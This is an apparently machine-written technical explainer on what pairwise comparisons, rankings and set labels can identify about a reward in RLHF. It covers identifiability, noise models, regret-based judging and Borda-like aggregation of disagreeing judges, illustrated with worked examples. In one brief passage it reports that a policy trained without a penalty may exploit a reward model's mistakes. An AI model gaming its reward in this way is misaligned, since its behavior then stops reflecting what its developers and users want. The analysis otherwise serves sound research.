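# What set labels, rankings and pairwise comparisons each reveal about a reward

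## Behaviors, rewards and the labels people give

Reward learning is a way of training AI systems on human judgment. People judge how good a system's behaviors are. A behavior is a single thing the system does, such as an answer to a prompt or a sequence of movements by a simulated robot. A program then estimates a reward for each behavior, a number for how good it is, choosing the rewards that best explain people's judgments. Developers train the system to produce behaviors with a high reward. The approach suits tasks in which people can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

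A judge might compare two answers, rank a list of them, give one verdict on a whole batch, or sort them into piles. The label format is what the judge sees and the kind of judgment the judge may give. The format matters because some facts about the reward can't be learned from labels of a given format, however many one collects.

### Fitting a reward and training on it

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to train a language model with human feedback. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and use the results to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts a reward. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Finally, developers use reinforcement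 learning to adjust the policy, the model that produces the answers, so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug and gets four answers. Answer A gives a correct method step by step. Answer B is correct but short. Answer C is short and too vague to help. Answer D is long and detailed but wrong, because it recommends bleach, which ruins wool. Suppose also that the rewards behind people's judgments are A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −1. Developers never see such numbers, but fixing them in advance lets us check what each format would recover.

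People are not perfectly consistent, so a worse answer sometimes wins a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to allow for this, makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of X − reward of Y)))

A beats B with a probability of about 0.73 because the gap between them is 1. The probability rises to about 0.88 against C, where the gap is 2, and 0.95 against D, where the gap is 3. B also beats C with a probability of about 0.73, since they are one unit apart. These figures depend on an assumed curve. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) places this curve in a wider family, in which the probability of winning is some increasing function of the gap and different functions represent different patterns of human error.

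Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's predicted reward minus the loser's. If the model predicts that A leads B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when a judge picks A and 1.31 when a judge picks B. If A wins 73% of the time, the average penalty is 0.58. The average would be 0.69 for a predicted gap of 0 and 0.66 for a gap of 2, so overstating A's lead also raises the penalty, and the minimum is at the true gap of 1. A real reward model computes its scores from features of the text rather than storing one number per answer, so a comparison between A and B also changes its predictions for answers that resemble them.

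Training then shifts the policy toward answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues work through, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favors high reward. If the four answers start out equally likely and β is 1, their probabilities become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If β is 3, A's probability rises to 95% and D's falls almost to zero. The sizes of the reward gaps therefore matter as well as the order, and when β is large, a small error in a gap can change the probabilities a lot.

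### What the judge looks at, and how the judge answers

A label format involves two separate choices. The first is whether to judge a single behavior or a whole set. The second is the form of the answer, which may be a yes or no, a score, a comparison, an ordering or a grouping. Published taxonomies make similar distinctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates arity (whether a judge rates something alone or relative to other things) from granularity (whether the thing rated is a step, a segment or an entire episode). *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also separates whether feedback is absolute or relative from the size of the target, which can be a set of episodes in the paper's formal definition.

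People confuse labels on single answers with labels on whole sets because many formats show several behaviors at once. A judge who ranks four answers gives each one its own place, while a judge who reports that at least one of the four is unacceptable labels only the set. The examples below show what a judge would report about the rug answers in each case, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and accepts any answer with a reward above −0.5, so that A, B and C pass and D fails.

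| Form of the answer | Unit: one answer | Unit: a set of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Acceptable? A yes, B yes, C yes, D no | Is any of the four unacceptable? Yes |
| Score | Stars out of five: A 5, B 4, C 3, D 2 | Average of the four, in stars: 3.5 |
| Comparison | A or B? A | {A, D} or {B, C}? Depends on how the judge weighs members |
| Ordering | A, then B, then C, then D | {A, B}, then {B, C}, then {C, D} |
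| Grouping | A with D (both long), B with C (both short) | {A, B} with {C, D} (each mixes long and short), {A, D} apart |

Several common formats are variants of these. A comparison can state how much better one answer is, as when the judge calls A "slightly better" than B and "significantly better" than D. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers build such grades into the Bradley–Terry model. A ranking can also cover only the top answers. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) treats picking the best answer, ranking the top few and ranking the full list as one format with different stopping points. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this format. For the rug, the best pick is A and the top two are A, then B.

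Approving a subset of answers labels each answer individually rather than the set as a whole. The judge sees all four and ticks some, which amounts to a yes or no for each. Which answers get ticked depends heavily on the instruction. A judge told to tick every acceptable answer ticks A, B and C, while a judge told to tick the best two ticks A and B. If all four answers were worse by 3, the first judge would tick nothing, but the second would still tick A and B, so the second judge's labels would not show the drop. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) trains on data of roughly this shape, contrasting a chosen group of answers with a rejected group. If {A, B, C} is chosen and {D} is rejected, the labels show that each of the three beats D, but not how the three rank among themselves.

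Comparing two sets adds another unknown, the pooling function, which is the rule that turns members' scores into a set's score. For example, {A, D} and {B, C} both average 0.5, but a judge who cares about the best member prefers {A, D}, and one who cares about the worst prefers {B, C}. This format suits questions about systems rather than single outputs. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers an expert who states a preference between two datasets of behavior, collected from two different agents. Some preferences can only be seen by comparing sets. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of an image generator asked for "a software engineer". A judge may have no preference between a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, and still prefer a mixed batch to one that shows only men.

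Grouping is also easy to confuse with labeling a group. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) saves judges' time by drawing a map of the states a simulated robot can be in and having the judge label whole regions at once. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm clusters similar moments of behavior and attaches an average reward to each cluster. Both formats label how good a group is, so they belong in the right-hand column as judgments of sets. In a true cluster judgment, the judge only sorts the behaviors into groups and doesn't rate them. The sorting may be unrelated to the reward. For example, a judge who sorts by length would put the best and the worst rug answers in the same pile.

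The unit can change even if the judge does nothing differently. A thumbs-down on answer D is a label on one behavior. If a developer wants to know which sentence of D went wrong, the same thumbs-down becomes one label on a set of sentences. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this with mathematical reasoning, training a model to score the steps of a solution from a single right-or-wrong label on the whole solution.

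*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which suggests measuring how much a label can reveal by counting those options. A comparison of two answers has 2 possible outcomes (without ties), a pick of the best from four has 4, ticking a subset of four has 16 and a full ranking of four has 24. Richer labels take more effort to give, and the sources disagree on which kinds are easy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds comparisons generally easier to supply than ratings, whereas *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier. Both could be right, because *Selecting the Best Few* uses a plain thumbs up or down, while a ten-point scale demands much more of a judge, who has to keep the same standard over hundreds of answers. The number of options only limits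 how much a label can reveal about the reward, and the label may reveal less. For example, there are 15 ways to sort four answers into groups, but none of them shows which group is better.

### What unlimited data would settle

A feature of the reward is identified when unlimited labels would determine its value. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) asks, before any estimation, whether only one value of the unknown is compatible with everything that data of this type could show. If two values are compatible, no statistical method can reliably find the right one.

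Too little data is a different problem, which more labels can solve. If ten judges compare A with B, there is about a one in ten chance that A wins five times or fewer, which could easily lead a developer to conclude that the two are equally good. After a thousand comparisons, A's share of wins will usually be within three percentage points of 73%, and the estimated gap will be close to 1.

Adding 10 to every reward gives A = 12, B = 11, C = 10 and D = 9. The gaps between rewards stay the same, and so do the chances of winning, so no number of comparisons could distinguish these rewards from the original ones. Liu and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons identify only differences in reward.

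Whether the scale of the rewards can be known also depends on the model. Some versions of the formula multiply the gap between rewards by a number for how consistent the judges are. Rewards of 4, 2, 0 and −2 with judges half as consistent then give the same chances as those computed above. The scale is known only if one fixes the judges' consistency by convention, which is why Tang and Feng speak of rewards identified up to a shift and a positive scaling, while Liu and colleagues mention only the shift.

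Whether such an ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinite data. They count this as harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in use. The shift is harmless for training a policy on the rug question, because a constant added to all four rewards cancels out of the new probabilities. It matters to someone deciding whether any of the four answers is fit to show a user. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 produce the same comparisons as rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4, but three answers are above the bar of −0.5 in the first case and none are in the second. A few thumbs up or down would distinguish the two cases.

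Sometimes a different question in the same format is enough. Suppose judges only ever see the four rug answers together and correctly report that at least one is unacceptable. However many times they repeat this label, it won't identify D as the unacceptable answer. But if they also see {A, B, C} once and correctly report that none of those is unacceptable, it must be D.

### Three fields with older versions of the problem

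Social choice theory is "the study of collective decision procedures and mechanisms" (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It covers how votes, preferences or judgments from many individuals can be combined into one collective result, and which desirable properties a voting rule can and cannot have together. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the twentieth century. The rug example assumed that everybody shared one reward. When judges hold different values, fitting a single reward to their feedback is a collective decision, even if nobody chose the rule for making it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the field's methods to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and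 how to combine it.

Learning-to-rank developed around search engines. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) defines it as learning a function that gives each document a relevance score, so that sorting by score yields a good list. Researchers divide its methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise, according to whether the fitting procedure handles one document, two or a whole list at a time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes most of these methods as applicable to human preferences. The three terms describe the fitting procedure, which may not match the kind of judgment people gave. For InstructGPT, people ranked several answers to a prompt, and the developers turned each ranking into all the pairs it implies, so a ranking of the four rug answers would become six comparisons.

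Multiple-instance learning deals with labels on sets, called bags, whose members are called instances. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) recounts a standard example from drug research. A molecule can fold into several shapes, and chemists may know that the molecule is active without knowing which shape is responsible. A common assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one instance is, just as a batch of answers is unacceptable if it contains one bad answer. Some researchers want to label new bags and others want to label the instances inside them, and a program that does well at labeling bags may not do well at labeling instances. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) notes that, under the common assumption, a program can classify every bag correctly while finding only one of the positive instances in each positive bag.

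## Checking which questions a label format can answer

Skalse and colleagues turn their condition for harmless ambiguity into a test that a developer who knows what the reward is for can run before collecting any labels, to check whether comparisons will be enough. Two rewards belong to the same group if they would produce exactly the same labels in the same proportions. Unlimited data would show which group contains the true reward, but not which reward in that group it is. The label format is therefore sufficient for a use if all the rewards within each group give the same result in that use. In symbols, if f turns a reward into labels and g turns a reward into the result the developer wants, then f(R) = f(R′) must imply g(R) = g(R′) for every pair of rewards.

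For the rug answers, comparisons pass this test for picking the best one, because adding a constant to every reward never changes which is highest. They fail it for deciding which answers are fit to show a user, since two rewards that produce the same comparisons can put the same answer on different sides of the bar. One such pair of rewards proves that a format is insufficient for a question, while proving that it is sufficient requires an argument that covers every pair in every group.

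The result also depends on which comparisons the judges make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons identify differences in reward only among the options they cover. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the labels, so no amount of such data would show whether A is better than C.

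### When one format adds to another

The same groups let us compare formats. One format is no more ambiguous than a second if any two rewards that look the same under the first also look the same under the second. The easiest way to show this is to compute the second format's label from the first's. For example, a full ranking of the four rug answers includes the best pick, so the ranking is no more ambiguous than the pick. It is strictly less ambiguous, because swapping the rewards of C and D changes the ranking but not the pick.

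Many pairs of formats have no such order. Comparisons and set labels are one example, and three possible rewards for two answers are enough to prove it:

| Rewards of A and B | How often A beats B | Does {A, B} contain anything above 1.5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 73% | No |
| 3 and 2 | 73% | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 27% | Yes |

The set label can separate the first two rows, but comparisons can't. The reverse holds for the last two rows. Both answers are above 1.5 in both of those rows, so the set label can't separate them, even if the judge also labels {A} and {B} on their own. Skalse and colleagues call two such formats incomparable.

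Combining two incomparable formats always removes some ambiguity, because each separates at least one pair of rewards that the other does not. A developer with both kinds of label can separate both pairs, and so learns more than they could from either kind alone. Some ambiguity may remain. For example, rewards of 4 and 3 would produce the same labels as rewards of 3 and 2 in both columns of the table.

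Skalse and colleagues did not study threshold labels on sets, but they found that most of the data sources they did study have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same. They suggest collecting data in several environments. The table shows that changing the label format can also help.

### Learning how much better one behavior is

Suppose judges never make mistakes and three answers have rewards A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0. If B had a reward of 2.9 instead, every comparison of two answers would come out the same way, since the order would still be A, B, C. But the change would affect whether a system that always gives B has a higher average reward than one that gives A half the time and C half the time.

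Comparing sets by their average separates the two cases. The set {A, C} averages 1.5. Two copies of B average 1 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, so {A, C} wins in the first case and loses in the second. A developer can locate B between A and C as precisely as desired by using larger sets with different mixes of A and C. For example, {A, C, C} averages 1, so it ties with three copies of B in the first case. The reward's overall shift and scale remain unknown.

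The method works only if judges go by the average. Judges who go by the best or worst member would give the same verdict in both cases.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same idea in the 1940s to measure the strength of people's preferences. They considered choices between lotteries, such as B for certain against an even chance of A or C. A set that people judge by its average is equivalent to a lottery that draws one member at random.

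*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows what can go wrong without this information. In its example, one language model corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, and another makes small improvements in style on two other prompts. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the medical correction is worth 100 and the style improvements only 0.2 each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the direction of each preference can always find the model the developer would most prefer. The labels show which answer is better on each prompt, but not how to weigh one prompt against another.

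### What comparisons of trajectories establish

Robots and game-playing programs act in many steps, and judges often compare recordings of them. A trajectory is a whole run from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of consecutive steps. Skalse and colleagues give each step a reward that can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. A run's value is the sum of these rewards, with later steps discounted by a known factor. The table gives their results for unlimited comparisons. "Noisy" judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry curve, with a known degree of consistency.

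| What judges compare | What stays unknown with noisy judges | What stays unknown with error-free judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps | At least the scale as well; in some environments, everything except the order of the steps' rewards and the zero point |
| Whole trajectories | How reward is spread along a run, a constant added to every run, and steps that no run can reach | At least the same, plus the scale; the full extent is an open question |
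| Lotteries over whole trajectories | (no theorem) | Exactly the same as for noisy judges of whole trajectories, plus the scale |

Two rewards can have the same total but spread it differently along a run. For example, one reward might give a robot 0 for entering a hallway and 10 for going on to the kitchen. Another might give it 4 for entering the hallway and 4 less for every way of leaving, so that the kitchen step earns 6. Without discounting, every run that passes through the hallway has the same total under both rewards, so comparing whole runs can't reveal the difference. Comparing fragments can, because a fragment that stops in the hallway keeps the extra 4. This change is an example of potential shaping, which is harmless for training a policy because it never changes which actions are best.

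Noisy comparisons of fragments also fix the zero point of the reward, which comparisons of rug answers never do. They can do this because the theorem allows comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. In practice, judges would have to say whether a step is better than nothing happening at all.

### Why mistakes carry information

The table shows that judges who make mistakes reveal more than judges who don't. If B is worth 1, an error-free judge prefers A (worth 3) every time, and does the same if B is worth 2.9. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers A 88% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second, so the win rate shows the size of the gap. The win rates also give the order, depending on which side of 50% each one falls, so noisy comparisons are never more ambiguous than error-free ones.

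Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If judges picked the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of the size of the gap, A would beat B 90% of the time in both cases, and the judges' mistakes would reveal nothing about intensity.

A developer can sometimes identify the reward without knowing the curve in advance. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of winning depends on the gap in reward, through some unknown curve that is the same everywhere. If the answers are varied enough, unlimited comparisons then identify the reward up to a separate shift for each prompt and one scale shared by all prompts. This works because gaps add up. Among the rug answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D equally often, at 73%, so these three gaps are equal whatever the curve. The gap between A and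 D is then three times as large, and A's win rate against D gives another point on the curve. If the curve came from the normal distribution, A would beat D 97% of the time, but the actual figure is 95%, so enough data would rule that curve out.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) is less optimistic. It calls recovering the true reward "difficult, if not impossible" when the curve is unknown, and it trains the policy using only the sign of each difference. The two works have different aims, and Kallus's result requires a rich set of answers whose gaps overlap. Both still assume that a curve links the reward gap to people's choices.

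Whitfill and Slocum give a reason to doubt that win rates measure how important an improvement is. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and almost everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both comparisons have win rates near 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Here the win rate measures how easy the difference is to see. I don't see how more comparisons of the same kind could fix this, since the labels would be identical if the two improvements really were equally important.

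They propose asking directly for the size of the gap. They collected more than 25,000 judgments in which people stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, though nobody actually had to pay. Labelers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. On new examples, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. The first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of number it had to predict, so the result shows that the amounts follow a learnable pattern but is weaker evidence that they measure importance correctly.

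Noise can also differ between answers, for instance because judges disagree more about some than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer both an average reward and a spread. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every win rate unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale. The paper adds two yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 2 and the noise follows a normal distribution, an answer that clears them 84% and 16% of the time has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears them 69% and 31% of the time, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Given unlimited data, these labels would identify both numbers even without the comparisons. In the paper's experiments, however, the bars came from the scores of other reward models or AI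 judges, so the results depend on the scale those scorers used.

### When the total reward is the wrong thing to compare

Skalse and colleagues let judges compare fragments of different lengths. Developers usually show judges two segments of equal length and assume that people prefer the one with the higher total reward (its partial return). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that under this assumption, unlimited comparisons can fail to identify the best policy in three situations.

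Even when judges make no mistakes, their comparisons may not show which choice is better. Suppose a safe action earns a reward of 0, while a risky one has an even chance of earning 11 or −10. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If the win were 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Judges who see only the outcomes would rank them the same way in both cases: win, safe, lose. The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose a robot can finish in one step with a reward of −10 or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better, but it would be worse if each of its steps had a reward of −6. Comparisons of single steps would be the same either way.

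The second situation is a task that can end at different times, and here noise doesn't help. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its best policy is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the robot gains 1 point per step instead, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Two segments of equal length gain the same amount from this change, so comparing them can't detect it. Comparing segments of different lengths would detect the change, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem on fragments.

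In the third situation, each segment is a single step, which reveals nothing about how much to discount the future. If a robot can have 1 point now or 2 points one step later, waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9 but worse with a factor of 0.4. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use single-step segments. The missing discount factor doesn't matter when a single answer ends the task, as in the rug example, but it does when a developer wants to train for the outcome of a long conversation.

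Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret instead, which is how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. In the gamble with a win of 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 even when it loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a win of 9, the regrets swap. Judges who go by regret would therefore prefer the better action in each case, and their labels would identify it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify the set of best policies, whether or not the judges make mistakes. They also collected comparisons from people watching a simulated delivery task, and found that regret predicted the choices better than partial return did and led to better policies.

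The guarantee requires judges to recognize the best action and to prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a bad decision that got lucky. In effect, they already know the best policy and are passing it on. This is plausible for a simple delivery task but much less so for work that the judges don't fully understand. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which extends this kind of analysis to tasks with several objectives, also attributes better identifiability to the regret model. This mathematical advantage is useful only if people judge this way.

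### Measuring the harm from what remains unknown

The test of Skalse and colleagues is pass or fail, and a format fails if two rewards in a group lead to even slightly different results. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* criticizes the test for this, and for being hard to apply outside simple cases. It proposes that the developer consider all rewards that fit the feedback. For each possible decision, the developer finds the largest loss under any of these rewards, then chooses the decision for which it is smallest. The largest loss for that decision measures how uninformative the feedback is for the choice the developer faces.

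In the earlier example, suppose a developer knows that A = 3 and C = 0, but knows only that B lies between them. The developer must choose between a system that always gives B and one that gives A or C with equal chances, for an average of 1.5. Either choice could turn out to be worse than the other by up to 1.5. If judges then report that {A, C} beats {B, B}, B must be below 1.5. The mixed system is therefore the right choice, and the worst loss falls to zero, although B's exact value is still unknown.

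The paper's experiment uses a simulated driver, Alice, who values the objects on a road differently. The task is to estimate how strongly Alice prefers one driving policy to another, and the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits, as most existing methods do, could produce an error of up to 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers, and a single-number estimate would not show this.

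The calculation treats each piece of feedback as true, so one mistaken comparison can exclude the real reward from the set. The paper's algorithm also covers only some combinations of feedback and use, mainly those where the use is estimating a preference between two policies.

### What four common uses require

Picking the best answer to one prompt requires the least information about the reward. Picking the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts requires more, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change which answers are selected. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this by subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged. When they kept the top 30% of answers in one dataset, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected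 answers for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had learned from pairwise comparisons, which do not determine these constants. Their original constants were still useful, presumably because of how the networks generalize, but the labels do not guarantee this.

A safety threshold needs a fixed zero point. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let judges reject all the answers and measure each answer's reward relative to that option. If rejecting everything has a reward of −0.5, judges who see only rug answer A accept it 92% of the time. If every answer's reward were 3 lower, they would accept it 38% of the time, so the drop shows up in these labels, though it wouldn't in comparisons. In Rho and Lee's experiments, choosing the best of 32 answers produced more than twice as many unacceptable results as generating a single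 answer, and a threshold learned from these labels cut such failures by 70%. However, their zero point is the judge's standard for each prompt, and people may tolerate more from a poem than from medical advice. A developer who wants one standard for every prompt has to ask for it explicitly.

Ambiguity in a reward that was harmless in one environment can matter in a new one. Suppose an action leads equally often to a dry floor, worth 1, and a wet floor, worth −1. A second reward that values them at −9 and 9 has the same average, 0, so watching an expert choose actions can't distinguish the two rewards. In a building where the action always leads to a dry floor, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any data of this kind, a reward that fits perfectly in training can imply any value for an action wherever the odds have changed. Comparisons of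 recorded runs avoid this problem because judges see where each step led, but these comparisons give no information about steps that could not happen in training.

| Use | What the labels must identify | What can stay unknown | Labels that would suffice with unlimited data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the best answer to a prompt | Which answer has the highest reward | The zero point, the scale and the sizes of the gaps | Comparisons, with or without noise |
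| Setting a safety threshold | Which side of a fixed bar each answer falls on | Differences between answers on the same side | Yes-or-no labels on single answers, all using the same bar |
| Trading off risk | The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes | One shift and one scale | Comparisons of lotteries, or of sets that judges weigh by their average; noisy comparisons if the noise model is right |
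| Transfer to a new environment | The reward of each step that can occur there, for each state it can lead to | The scale, and changes such as potential shaping that never affect the best action | Noisy comparisons of fragments of different lengths, if they cover all those steps |

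## Pooling pairwise comparisons from people who disagree

So far, all the judges have shared one reward, and a win rate of 73% has meant that each judge picks the better answer 73% of the time. Judges who never make mistakes would produce the same win rate if 73% preferred one answer and the rest preferred the other. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases alike and assigns each answer a single reward. When judges disagree, these rewards may not match any judge's own, and fitting the model acts as a voting rule.

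Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and asks for an opinion. Reply A is a blunt critique, reply B mixes criticism with praise, and reply C is pure praise. Among the judges, 60% want honesty and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% want tact and rank them B, C, A. The judges make no mistakes, so A beats B in 60% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, while B always beats C.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

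The Borda score of an answer is its chance of beating another answer drawn at random from the comparison pool. A scores 60%, B scores 70% (the average of 40% and 100%), and C scores 20%. Borda's election rule, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower, produces the same order.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score if comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each answer any reward at all. The proof has three steps:

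1. Consider what happens to the average penalty if we raise the reward of answer X slightly. Comparisons between X and another answer Z contribute a change proportional to the predicted chance that X beats Z, minus the actual share of judges who prefer X.
2. At the best fit, a slight change in X's reward makes no difference to the penalty, so these contributions add up to zero. X's average predicted win rate must therefore equal its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
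3. An answer with reward t has an average predicted win rate of f(t), the average over the pool of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − reward of Z))). This function is the same for every answer (counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie), and it rises with t. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

For the poem, the best fit is A = 1.24, B = 1.55 and C = 0. It gets every single comparison wrong:

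| Comparison | Share of judges | Prediction of the best fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The averages are nevertheless right. A's two predictions average 60%, as step 2 requires, and B's predictions of 58% and 82% average 70%.

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, which makes A a Condorcet winner, yet the fitted reward ranks B first. Training then widens B's lead. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 3, the trained policy gives B 71% of the time and A 28%. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants, since 40% of the judges rank A last and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers, and report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

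### What the fit recovers when no scores lie behind the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, don't assume that a reward produced the comparisons. For each pair that appears in the data, unlimited comparisons determine one number, the share of the time that one answer beats the other. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce all these shares only if the odds multiply. If X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at 3 to 1, X must beat Z at 6 to 1. When the shares don't fit this pattern, Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between actual and predicted shares, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it.

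How often judges see each pair can therefore change the order of the fitted rewards, even with unlimited data and no change in the judges' opinions. The fit for the poem assumed that judges saw all three pairs equally often. If they saw A against B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would get the same reward. If they saw it three times as often, A would come first.

The mix of answers in the pool matters for the same reason. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of judges and three answers. The two leading answers are equally common in the pool, and raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses their order. The paper also examines 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, estimating how much different groups of respondents liked each option. In 306 questions,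 some change in the mix of options would alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 some change would alter the top option. Adding near-duplicates of an answer changes the mix, so it can also change the winner.

A perfect fit doesn't prove that people share a reward either. Suppose a developer builds comparisons without asking anyone to judge the answers, always drawing the winner from a strong model and the loser, independently, from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly. The reward it recovers for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing that answer and the weak model's. If the strong model writes X 20% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and the weak model writes X 10% of the time and Y 20% of the time, X wins 80% of the comparisons between them.

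### Majority cycles

Now suppose the judges of the poem form three equal groups. The first ranks the replies A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

No set of rewards can reproduce these results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds win rate requires a reward gap of 0.69. The three gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A would add up to 2.08, but they must sum to zero because the path ends where it began. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through this case. If judges see all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison,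 just as it would if every judge were indifferent.

When some pairs in a cycle are compared less often than others, the fitted ranking reverses the majority preference on the pair with the fewest comparisons. If judges never compare A with C, the fit ranks the replies A, B, C and reproduces the two observed win rates exactly. It also predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%, and this error can't be detected from the data.

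Dong and colleagues add that whether a reward model has to fit a cycle depends on which answers its features distinguish. If A and C have the same features, the model must give them equal rewards. This removes the three-way cycle, but the model then can't reflect that most judges prefer C to A. Richer features remove this error but expose more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with features of intermediate richness. Adding features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a model can give them no weight. The rise in error with very rich features therefore presumably comes from the difficulty of finding that fit.

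### Two populations with the same comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model is only partly to blame for these problems. Some information about disagreement is missing from the comparisons themselves, as two more populations of judges show:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rankings | Half A, B, C; half C, B, A | Half B, A, C; half C, A, B |
| Result of every pairwise comparison | 50–50 | 50–50 |
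| First choices | Half A, half C | Half B, half C |
| Reply in everyone's top two | B | A |

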